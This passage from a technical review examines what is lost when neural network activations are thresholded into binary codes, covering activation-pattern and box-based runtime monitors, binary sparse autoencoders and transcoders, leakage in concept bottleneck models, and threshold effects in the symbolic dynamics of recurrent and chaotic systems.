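| | 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The digit classifier made 119 errors. When the monitor required an exact match, it caught 69% of them but also flagged 684 correct answers. Allowing two differences reduced these false alarms to 41, but the monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

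The strictest stop-sign monitor flagged 32.92% of the images, although the traffic-sign network misclassified only 3.27% of its test images. Allowing two differences removed 61 of the 71 false alarms and made the monitor miss only one more error. With so few errors, though, one or two images could change this result.

A false alarm is not necessarily a fault in the monitor, since the network can still give the right answer for an unfamiliar image. Missed alarms are more worrying for a safety audit. The monitor builds its allowed set from training images that the network labelled correctly, so it accepts any unsafe behaviour that occurred alongside a correct answer in training.

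### Storing ranges

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) developed a monitor that stores the range of each neuron's values over the training data instead of on/off codes. The ranges for one category form a box with one dimension per neuron, and the monitor flags any input whose neuron values fall outside the box for the category the network chose.

A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) suggests measuring it by dividing the box into a grid. In the paper's example, five training inputs on two neurons form one group of three and another of two. The box around all five has 25 cells, while separate boxes around the two groups cover only 7. The single box would also accept new inputs in the other 18 cells, where there were no training inputs. For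 this reason, Henzinger and colleagues first sort the training activations into clusters and give each cluster its own box.

They tested the monitor by training networks on only some of the categories in a dataset and then showing them all of the categories, so that a good monitor should flag the unfamiliar ones. On the digits, it took about 8 seconds to build, not counting the clustering, and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images while watching four layers. The on/off monitor took 48 and 17 seconds with a single layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan report that later versions avoid this problem by storing the codes as plain lists and comparing them in parallel on graphics chips.)

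Enlarging the boxes involves the same compromise as allowing more differences between codes. On digits with five familiar and five unfamiliar categories, Henzinger and colleagues could remove all false alarms by enlarging the boxes by 9%, but larger boxes also accept more unfamiliar images. More training data is a better remedy. When they built the boxes from the familiar categories in the test set as well as the training set, the false alarms disappeared, and the monitor often detected nearly as many unfamiliar images as before. This shows what complete data could achieve, but in practice an auditor doesn't have future inputs.

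A single extreme training input can widen a neuron's range. *RangeAD* (2026) therefore sets each range by quantiles, for example at 1%, which leaves the most extreme training values outside. Familiar inputs will then sometimes fall outside a range too. If 1% of values lay beyond each end of every range, and 100 neurons varied independently, 87% of familiar inputs would fall outside at least one range. To allow for this, a monitor described in the survey by Cheng and colleagues raises a warning only when more than a set number of neurons are outside their ranges.

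### More than one bit per neuron

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* combines the two approaches by using two bits per neuron, which distinguish four ranges instead of two. The codes record which neurons were active together and roughly how strongly. But it is harder to tell when two codes are similar. If the four ranges have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two positions, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one. The number of differing bits therefore no longer has a physical meaning, a problem noted in the 2023 survey.

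A thermometer code avoids this by switching on one more bit at each level: 000, 001, 011, 111. The number of bits that differ between two codes then equals the number of levels between the two activations. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor built into hardware, uses such codes with a third symbol besides 0 and 1. It reduces the network's behaviour to eight numbers and encodes their trusted ranges, rather than monitoring individual neurons.

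The two-bit proposal also addresses false alarms caused by tiny changes in the input, such as different lighting. For each training image, the program calculates how far each neuron's activation could move if the input changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. If the activation could cross a threshold, the monitor accepts the symbols on both sides. The monitor therefore never flags an input within Δ of a training image, even if the change makes the network behave unsafely.

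On a laboratory race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, ice and construction sites about as often as before. A car that processes ten images per second would have a false alarm about every 80 seconds on average, instead of every 16. Some other monitors tested there had no false alarms, but also raised very few warnings.

### Which unfamiliar inputs?

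In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) compared on/off information with exact values in the same kind of monitor. Their image classifiers contain channels, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. For each channel, they recorded the share of positions at which it was on, its lowest value or its highest value. They built boxes from each summary and scored new images by how many of their values fell outside the boxes.

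The two classifiers were trained on small photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) and 100 categories (CIFAR-100). The table gives the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%.

| What the monitor records | 10 categories, very different images | 10 categories, similar images | 100 categories, very different images | 100 categories, similar images |
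|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions that are on | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| Lowest value | 94.3% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
| Highest value | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Activations just before the output | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |

On/off information did best at recognizing images that were very different from the 10 training categories, such as handwritten digits. It did worst with unfamiliar photographs that resembled the 100 training categories. Knowing which channels are active may be enough to notice a new kind of image, while finer distinctions seem to depend more on the strength of the response. The on/off information used here still keeps more than a binary code does, because it counts how often a channel is on instead of recording a single bit. Using all four kinds of information together never gave the worst result. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*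 (2025) also combines kinds of information, using the strength of the response and the number of active neurons to monitor language models.

An auditor who cares about subtle failures should therefore test a monitor on inputs that closely resemble the training data. The 2023 survey criticizes the field for lacking rigorous methods for designing and testing monitors, and cites its own experiment as an example, because the only unfamiliar inputs given to the digit classifier were images of clothing.

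Wu and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a monitor misses errors because of the summary or because of the network. They build one set of boxes from inputs the network classified correctly and another from inputs it misclassified. The monitor accepts a new input if it falls only in a box of the first kind. If the input falls in both kinds, the monitor marks it as uncertain, much as rough-set theory assigns an input to the boundary region. It rejects all other inputs.

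The auditor can then shrink the boxes. If the overlap disappears, the boxes were too coarse. If it remains, Wu and colleagues conclude that the network's own activations do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Boxes small enough to hold one input each will hardly ever overlap, so the auditor also has to check that new inputs still fall inside them. The same test would work for *SEMTRA*'s conflicts. If adding attributes and using finer ranges made the conflicts much rarer on new images, the original symbols would have caused them.

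## Does the strength of a feature carry information that its presence does not?

A feature's strength often carries information that its presence does not, though auditors can answer many yes-or-no questions from presence alone. Strength means the feature's activation, and presence means only that the activation is above a threshold. Researchers have compared the two in language models, by forcing features to be either on or off, and in classifiers that must reach their answers through named concepts.

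### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's representation as a short list of active features. It usually has many more features than the representation has numbers, but only a few are active at a time. A common version keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W₁x + c₁)

x̂ = W₂z + c₂

Here x is the original representation, z holds the strengths of the features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the constant c₂. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the squared distance |x − x̂|².

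Suppose a feature has strength 1 in half of the cases where it is active and 3 in the other half. If the autoencoder had to add the same amount every time, the best choice would be 2, which is wrong by 1 in every case. It could avoid this error by using a second feature with the same direction. The first feature would add 1 in all of these cases, and the second would add another 2 when the strength is 3.

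### Forcing features to be on or off

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained networks with every positive strength replaced by 1 after the TopK step. Ordinary training follows slopes, and a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so they substituted the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

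Many features are easy to interpret when they are strong and hard to interpret when they are weak. One feature in a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, responded to documentation inside Python code in the top seven deciles of its strength, but to all sorts of text in the lower three. The suspicion that networks carry unreadable information in weak activations motivated restricting features to on or off, which would prevent this.

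To measure interpretability, the researchers gave another language model, Llama 3.1, 40 passages in which a feature was active and asked it to write an explanation. The model then used that explanation to distinguish 50 passages with the feature from 50 random ones without it. The researchers scored its answers by F1, which is high only when both misses and false alarms are few. In a second test, the model judged whether a highlighted word activated the feature. They tested 100 features in each of four layers.

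Binary features were as easy to explain as continuous ones, or easier, in every layer and for every value of k. But when the researchers replaced a layer's real output with the binary transcoder's, the language model's next-word predictions worsened more than they did with a continuous transcoder. The binary features therefore left out more of what the model uses.

The advantage in interpretability also disappeared in the small model when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens (words or parts of words), while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. Frequent binary features tended to have low scores. In a made-up example where 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57.

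Which average an auditor should use depends on the question. Someone who reads the active features at a typical token will mostly see frequent ones, so the weighted average better describes what they see. For an auditor looking for a rare behaviour, a clear feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens may be more important than its weight in that average.

The weighted result may not hold for larger models. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which has about 12 times as many parameters, binary features scored higher on both tests even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on highlighted words and 0.70 against 0.67 on whole passages. That comparison is based on one training run, while the small model's transcoders had three each.

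A binary feature can also score highly without being a reliable detector. One feature, explained as "the verb 'search' or its variants", had perfect scores on both tests but stayed off at several instances of the word in the same passages. The scoring missed this because its negative examples were random text, which rarely mentions searching. An auditor could reasonably treat the feature being on as a sign of searching, but could not rule out searching when it was off.

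### Recognizing concepts with binary features

Binary features did surprisingly well on sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can recognize a concept from a few features. The table gives average scores for the small model. Fine-tuning here means further training to keep the language model's predictions close to the originals when the transcoder is in place.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
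|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues write that binary transcoders did worse until they were fine-tuned, but their own figures show the binary transcoders ahead in three of the four layers before fine-tuning. They were behind only in the first layer, and they stayed behind there after fine-tuning.

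A binary code can score well on probes and still give a poor reconstruction. A probe tests only whether one concept is present, while the reconstruction has to supply everything that later layers use.

### Where the missing information may go

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information normally stored in weak activations moves into the frequent, unreadable features. The example with strengths of 1 and 3 shows how this could happen. The second feature means "the first feature is strong" and has no topic of its own. Someone who looked only at the passages where it fired might not work that out. If several topics shared such a feature, it would fire often and seem to have no consistent meaning.

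The firing rates fit this hypothesis but do not test it. A direct test would be to check whether the frequent binary features predict the strengths that a continuous transcoder assigns to the same tokens. The frequent features might instead supply a rough correction unrelated to the strength of any particular feature.

There is better evidence that hard-to-interpret features affect the model's predictions. The researchers sorted binary features into groups by interpretability, with about the same number of firings in each group, and switched off one group at a time. All the groups had the same effect on the predictions except the two most interpretable, which had a larger effect. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the hard-to-interpret features as noise.

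From these results, Quirke and colleagues suspect that no method can fully split a network's activations into features with one meaning each, but they say they cannot prove it. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt at least part of this. They also trained features that are either on or off, but added one penalty for features that fire often and another for features that fire together. The first penalty is proportional to −p log₂ p, where p is the share of inputs on which a feature fires. This quantity is 0.5 for a feature that fires on half the inputs and 0.07 for one that fires on 1% of them. They report that their method produced no very frequent features and more interpretable ones than any method they compared it with.

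Using bits thus does not have to produce frequent features, but penalizing those features does not preserve the information they might have carried. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that rounding loses information, and they offer a variant that combines several bits into one graded value. They describe this as a trade-off between cleaner features and a smaller loss.

The method also correctly estimated how much information a set of artificial data contained. Each example was a sum of randomly chosen directions, and every direction was either fully included or left out. Reducing this data to binary symbols therefore lost no information about strength, so the test provides little evidence about a language model in which strengths vary.

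An auditor who applies a threshold to an ordinary sparse autoencoder may lose more information than either study suggests. Both studies trained the features as bits from the start, so other features could learn to make up for the missing strengths. Features trained with continuous strengths were not trained to do this. With the Python feature, for example, an auditor could set the threshold just below the top seven deciles and get a symbol that nearly always means documentation. The weaker activations would then count as absent, although the autoencoder still uses them in its reconstruction.

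### Classifying text with binary features

Several safety-related tasks seem to need little more than one bit per feature. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders for three of Google's Gemma 2 models to detect harmful prompts, toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. For each text, they added up each feature's strengths over all tokens and recorded 1 if the total exceeded 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear classifier predicted each text's label from these bits.

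The bits did better than both word counts and a classifier trained on the model's activations at the last token. For toxic messages in several languages, the F1 score was 0.85 to 0.90 with bits and 0.80 to 0.85 with the activations. Bits from the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also predicted whether a 9-billion-parameter model would answer a factual question correctly, nearly as well as the larger model's own bits did.

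These bits record whether a feature's total strength across the text passes a threshold, which is not quite the same as whether the feature was present. A feature with a strength of 0.3 on each of four tokens has a total of 1.2 and gets a 1, while a feature that reaches 0.9 on a single token gets a 0. The total depends on strength and on the length of the text, so the bits keep some information about strength, and the threshold removes the rest.

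The comparison with activations also changes two things at once, because the bits summarize the whole text and the activations come only from its last token. Measuring what binarization loses requires comparing bits with strengths from the same features. Gallifant and colleagues made this comparison using only the strongest features at each token. Binarizing those features could make the results worse, and their strengths sometimes did slightly better than the full set of bits. They preferred the bits because the difference was small and the calculation was simpler.

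In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a random 60 of their 113 classification datasets. They took each feature's highest strength in each input text, applied the same threshold of 1, and gave the classifier 128 features. Binarized features did worse than continuous ones, though the paper's main text reports only that binarization does not significantly help.

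This was not an exact repetition. The feature with a strength of 0.3 on four tokens gets a 1 when the strengths are added but a 0 when only the highest one counts. Gallifant and colleagues' classifier could also use all the autoencoder's thousands of features. With so many bits, related features can probably make up for some of the missing strengths, as the second feature did in the example with strengths of 1 and 3. With only 128 bits, fewer related features are available to do this.

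Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the advantage of continuous features depends on the baseline. Continuous features pooled over the whole text beat classifiers trained on last-token activations on 19.6% of the datasets. When those classifiers could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. Some of the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues report for bits may likewise come from using the whole text.

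One of the features in the same work shows what an auditor can do with strengths. It responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known collection that people had labelled for grammar. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, the five that activated it most had strengths between 14.4 and 23.1, and most of them were plainly wrong, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." This led the researchers to check the labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of them. With a threshold of 1, those five sentences would have had the same symbol as one with a strength of 1.1, and nobody would have known where to start looking. (A classifier trained on the activations led to the same discovery, but it too ranked the sentences by a graded score.)

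Another feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English. It responded more weakly in every other language tested, and not at all in French. A threshold high enough to suit the English phrase could hide the weaker responses, and no threshold could make the feature detect the phrase in French.

A good score on one classification task does not show that the binary symbols preserve other distinctions. If a feature has a strength of 2 for insults and 20 for death threats, both get the symbol 1. An auditor can no longer tell the threats from the insults from this symbol, but the score for detecting toxic messages stays the same.

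### How a concept score can carry a second message

Concept bottleneck models, such as the one in the *SEMTRA* comparison, allow a more direct test because people choose what each symbol is supposed to mean. The first part of the model predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has a solid-coloured breast. The second part, the label predictor, then predicts the species from those concept predictions alone. People can check the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

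The first part normally produces a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and a person reads any score above 0.5 as "present". Researchers call the concepts soft if the label predictor receives these scores directly, and hard if it receives only 0s and 1s. With soft concepts, the label predictor can treat 0.6 and 0.9 differently even though the person reads both as "present".

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found this with two woodpecker species. The concepts they had kept did not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers when read as yes or no, but the label predictor still separated them by whether the score for a solid breast pattern was above or below 70%.

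They call the extra information leakage and define it as

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, ĉ the soft scores and c the hard concepts. H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. Suppose that the two woodpeckers are equally common, that both count as having a solid breast, and that one always gets a score of 0.6 and the other 0.9. The hard concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the score removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit. If one bird in ten of each species got the other's score, the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

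In this definition, c holds the human annotators' answers, but an auditor usually has the thresholded scores instead. If c holds those scores, leakage equals I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c), the loss from discretization defined earlier, applied to concepts instead of neurons. The two versions of leakage can differ because thresholded scores sometimes don't match the annotators' answers about whether a concept is present.

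To find where leakage occurs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo first build a decision tree from the hard concepts. Each leaf contains inputs that those concepts do not separate further. They then split each leaf with a second tree, using the soft scores of the concepts that led to it. If the split makes the labels less mixed, the drop in entropy estimates the leakage in that leaf.

One experiment used handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s described by their length, thickness and width. With concept scores trained separately from the label, only three of the 15 leaves could be split. The largest gain was 0.230 bits, which raised accuracy in that leaf from 45% to 58%. With concepts and labels trained together, the same leaf gained 0.968 bits and its accuracy rose to 81%. The larger leak is expected, because joint training rewards the model for adjusting its concept scores to help predict the label.

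### Two models with the same concepts

Checking whether a model predicts the concepts correctly does not reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained pairs of models that were almost equally accurate on both concepts and labels. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. A model that relies on the concepts alone should get better, or at least no worse. The last column shows how far each model's accuracy then fell below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts.

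| Artificial dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | less leakage | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| TabularToy | more leakage | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | less leakage | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| dSprites | more leakage | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | less leakage | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
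| 3dshapes | more leakage | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.4 points |

In the last pair, both models got essentially every concept and label right, so an auditor who read the concepts as present or absent would have seen the same correct answers from both. But one model depended so heavily on the exact scores that replacing them with the true concepts ruined its predictions.

Parisini and colleagues warn that this test can miss leakage, since a model may respond well to corrections and still use extra information. They therefore propose a measure for each concept i:

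leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The first measure compares how much information the model's score for a concept gives about the label with how much the true concept gives, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. The second makes the same comparison for the information one concept's score gives about another concept. Both measures were close to zero in models with hard concepts. Across eight settings, including photographs of birds and images of skin lesions, the correlation between the first measure and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

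A low value does not prove that nothing has leaked. The measure considers one score at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when two scores are combined, as with the unsafe behaviour that depended on neurons c and d. It also subtracts one quantity of information from another, so the result is zero if a score loses some of what the true concept reveals about the label and gains the same amount of something else. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's conditional definition would count that gain as leakage.

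In the experiments, leakage increased when training put less weight on predicting the concepts correctly. More weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much made the label predictions worse. Scores with an unlimited range leaked more than scores between 0 and 1. Missing concepts can also encourage leakage. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, which measures how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may learn to store that information in the grade score, and a doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

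### What hard concepts cost

Hard concepts stop this kind of leakage if the model learns them separately from the label. If it learns them together with the label, even a 0 or 1 could come to mean something other than the concept's name. Hard concepts also reduce accuracy, by amounts that vary a great deal. Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared hard and soft concepts on digits described by six measurements of their shape, on birds with 45 of the 112 usual concepts, and on hospital records with 18 concepts about organ failure. The label predictor in the table is a small network designed to produce logical rules.

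| Label accuracy | Digits | Birds | Survival in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 46.3% | 56.1% | 82.7% |
| Soft concepts, learned before the label | 52.3% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| Soft concepts, learned together with the label | 98.2% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| Network without concepts | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The digits are the clearest case. Rough measurements of length, thickness and slant are not enough to tell ten digits apart, and with hard concepts the model was wrong more than half the time. With soft concepts learned together with the label, it was almost always right, even though the accuracy of its concepts fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. The soft scores must have carried information about which digit it was. In the hospital data, soft scores added only about one percentage point, so an auditor there would lose little by requiring hard concepts.

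Soft concepts also made the rules less faithful. When the model learned the concepts before the label, the logical rules taken from its label predictor had a fidelity of 78% on digits, 47% on birds and 56% on the hospital data. Ragkousis and Parbhoo attribute this to missing concepts, which leave some inputs matching the rules for several labels.

### The case for some leakage

In the bird experiment, the researchers had removed more than half of the concepts on purpose. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets in real applications are usually incomplete too, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. A set is complete only if the input reveals almost nothing more about the label once the concepts are known. A model that has to recognize reptiles without a concept for scales must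 either get that information elsewhere or make mistakes.

He therefore distinguishes harmful leakage from a benign kind that makes the model more accurate and still lets people correct its concepts. He proposes training the model to also predict the label well when given the true values of all the concepts. He reports that models trained this way can use leaked information without losing accuracy or their ability to benefit from corrections. The large shortfalls that Parisini and colleagues measured come from models that had not learned to predict well from true concept values, which training can address directly.

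Critics of leakage also object that a person can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This reply is less convincing for an audit. A model with hard concepts may be wrong more often, but its output follows from the bits, so an auditor can trace every mistake to them. With soft concepts, two inputs can have the same bits and different outputs, even when the leakage is benign. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections much less reliable when the inputs change. He considers the worry that models learn misleading shortcuts legitimate, though not specific to concept models.

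Both sides could accept leakage that an auditor can see. The tree built by Ragkousis and Parbhoo lists each place where a soft score affects the label, with its threshold. An auditor who knows about the cut at 70% can add it to the code and record a score of 0.6 as "possibly solid" and one of 0.9 as "clearly solid", which gives the two woodpeckers different symbols. But the tree allows soft scores only in the leaves that hard concepts could not split, which limits its accuracy. On the bird photographs, a decision tree was right 46.5% of the time with hard concepts and 55.6% with soft scores throughout. The restricted tree was right 47.4% of the time, so it gained only about a tenth as much.

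## What do thresholds hide when a network runs over many steps?

When a network runs over many steps, two states with the same binary code may lead to different outputs later. Monitors of single-step networks, such as image classifiers, avoid this problem because the network gives its answer right after the monitor reads its activations. But a recurrent network carries its activations forward as it reads a sequence, and a language model writes one token after another, so a small difference between states can grow over later steps.

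*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) begins with the definition of a state from automata theory, in which two internal states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. A threshold, however, compares them at a single moment.

### A thousand states that look like one

Kolen ran a recurrent network of three neurons without further input. The network output A when the first neuron's activation was below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 states within a radius of 0.01, in a space where every activation lies between −1 and 1. At first all the states gave A, and one step later all gave B. At step seven they fell on both sides of the threshold for the first time. At step ten all gave A again. By step 17 they were spreading out along a sheet, and by step 50 they covered the whole attractor, the set of states the network ends up in.

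An auditor who read the symbols at the start or at step ten would have seen one symbolic state covering activations with a thousand different futures. In an automaton built from the symbols, the same symbol would sometimes lead to A and sometimes to B, so an auditor might conclude that the network behaves randomly, even though its exact activations at each step completely determine those at the next.

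Smaller regions only postpone the problem. If differences double at every step, halving the width of each region makes predictions reliable for one more step, so ten extra bits of precision add only ten steps.

### One wheel, two kinds of grammar

Kolen's other demonstration concerns the kind of automaton an observer infers. A bicycle wheel with a white dot on it spins, and at regular intervals the observer writes "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if the dot is on the right. The dot spends equal time on each side, so the record alternates between runs of r and runs of l, and the lengths of these runs differ by at most one.

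Kolen pools the records of wheels with many different speeds. The resulting language contains rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n. A finite automaton cannot recognize it, because it would have to store an unlimited count, but a machine with a stack can, by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l. The language is therefore context-free. If the observer adds a third region, c, between the other two, without changing the wheels, three runs have to match. One stack cannot check that, so the language moves up to the next class, context-sensitive.

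The high complexity comes from pooling all the speeds. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of r–l pair, or seven kinds of r–c–l triple, and a finite list covers those, so the demonstration does not prove that a given network is too complex for an automaton. It does show that the kind of automaton a system appears to resemble depends partly on where the observer drew the regions.

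### When one bit per step is enough

Symbolic dynamics is the branch of mathematics that studies moving systems through such records. Ideally, it divides a system's possible states into regions so that each record belongs to only one trajectory. Such a division is called a generating partition. *Causation entropy from symbolic representations of dynamical systems* characterizes generating partitions by this property, and *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) adds that the symbols then contain complete information about the system's motion.

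The tent map is a simple example. It moves a number x between 0 and 1 to

f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 1/2|

so it doubles x below 1/2 and gives 2 − 2x above. A threshold at 1/2 is generating. Each further symbol halves the interval in which the starting point can lie, so ten symbols locate it to within about a thousandth. One bit per step can therefore be enough to reconstruct where a trajectory began, although it still does not predict the steps that follow the record.

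Now suppose the observer puts the threshold at 0.6 and writes "a" below it and "b" above it. The points 0.45 and 0.55 are both below 0.6, and both move to 0.9, so their records agree forever. The points 0.225 and 0.275, which lead to 0.45 and 0.55, also share a record. If the system did something unsafe only between 0.5 and 0.6, the trajectory from 0.275 would be unsafe at its second step and the one from 0.225 would not, but no record of any length would distinguish them.

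Each step in the band between 0.4 and 0.6 doubles the number of possible histories. A typical trajectory is in that band one step in five, so after 100 steps about 2²⁰, or a million, different histories have the same record and the same final state.

### Why a better threshold may look worse

Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, measured the effect of a misplaced threshold by counting records. If Nₙ is the number of different records of length n, the topological entropy is the long-run growth rate

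h = lim sup (ln Nₙ) / n

With the threshold at 1/2, every string of the two symbols can occur, so Nₙ = 2ⁿ and the entropy h is ln 2, or 0.693. With the threshold at 0.6, the number of records grows by a factor of only about 1.755 per step, and h is 0.562. With the threshold at 0 or 1, there is only one record, so h is zero.

Bollt and colleagues tried 1,024 thresholds on a trajectory of about a million points. As the threshold moved away from 1/2, the entropy fell in irregular steps, with flat stretches and places where it rose again, and an exact calculation confirmed this. The entropy can rise because strings that become impossible at one threshold may become possible again further on, through different trajectories. Their example is the string abbba, for which the following trajectories are easy to check.

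| Threshold | Trajectory that gives abbba |
|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 |
| 0.3125 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08 |

An auditor therefore cannot rely on small adjustments to find the best threshold. Moving the threshold towards its best value may reduce the number of different records for a while, which would look like a loss of information.

Bollt and colleagues found similar curves for the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional chaotic system, and for measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction. Their longer article, *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition?* (2001), reports that the loss of entropy can be extreme, that many distinct trajectories may produce the same record, and that in many chaotic systems the right boundary is probably not a simple line. This matters for binarized audits because a fixed threshold on each neuron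 can only make straight cuts. *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026) describes one way to approximate the right boundary using the system's unstable periodic orbits. These trajectories repeat exactly, but any small disturbance drives the system away from them.

In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Jost and Pfante use information theory to analyse thresholds on one-humped maps such as the tent map. They show that the set of impossible symbol strings changes where the threshold passes periodic points, which the map eventually returns to. They also evaluate a measure of closure, which concerns whether the symbols work as a description without reference to the underlying state. Its local minima lie at thresholds where the set of impossible strings changes.

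They also find that the threshold affects how each symbol depends on earlier ones. With the tent map's threshold at 1/2 and a random starting point, the record is like a series of fair coin tosses. At 0.6, the chance of b is 1/6 after "ab" but 1/2 after "bb". A first-order Markov chain, which uses only the latest symbol to predict the next, would give 1/4 in both cases.

### Networks that settle into a few states

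Chaotic systems are a hard case because they pull nearby states apart, while other networks pull them together. Kolen mentions researchers who forced states together by giving the network neurons with only two outputs, or by making it cluster its states during training. He also accepts that a network's internal motion may not matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will throw the network away. An auditor, however, has to describe the network that people will use.

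Ordinary training can also produce a few stable states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) tested this in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of languages defined by simple rules for strings of a's and b's. One language contains every string without three a's in a row, and another contains every string with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Merrill and Tsilivis trained recurrent networks with 100 tanh neurons until the networks classified all held-out strings correctly.

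To extract an automaton, they first build a tree with a separate state for every beginning of every sample string. They then merge two states if the network accepts or rejects both and if the angle between their activations is small enough:

cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ

where h₁ and h₂ are the two lists of activations and κ is the tolerance. A final step removes redundant states without changing which strings the automaton accepts.

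With 300 sample strings and κ = 0.01, this method recovered the correct automaton for the first six languages in all five runs. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of the five and averaged 99.6% agreement with the network. Clustering the activations with k-means, which sorts them into a fixed number of groups, also worked for the first six languages but reached only 57% agreement for the seventh.

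The tolerance κ had a large effect. For the language ab, abab, ababab and so on, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which the final step removed.

Merrill and Tsilivis explain their success by saturation. A tanh neuron is saturated when its activation is practically −1 or 1. If all neurons are saturated, a threshold at zero loses nothing at any step. For networks that are only nearly saturated, they prove that merging two states is safe if

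√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε)

where d is the number of neurons and ε is the distance between each state and its saturated version, after scaling the states to length 1. With 100 neurons and κ = 0.01, ε has to be below about 0.029. If it is 0.1 or more, the formula does not guarantee safety for any tolerance. They did not check this condition in their experiments, because a small κ worked without it.

Longer training made extraction easier, even after the network had stopped making mistakes. For one language, networks trained for 2 and 20 rounds both made no errors on the held-out strings, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer samples from the network trained for 20 rounds. Two networks with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how well symbols describe them.

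### Splitting states when their futures differ

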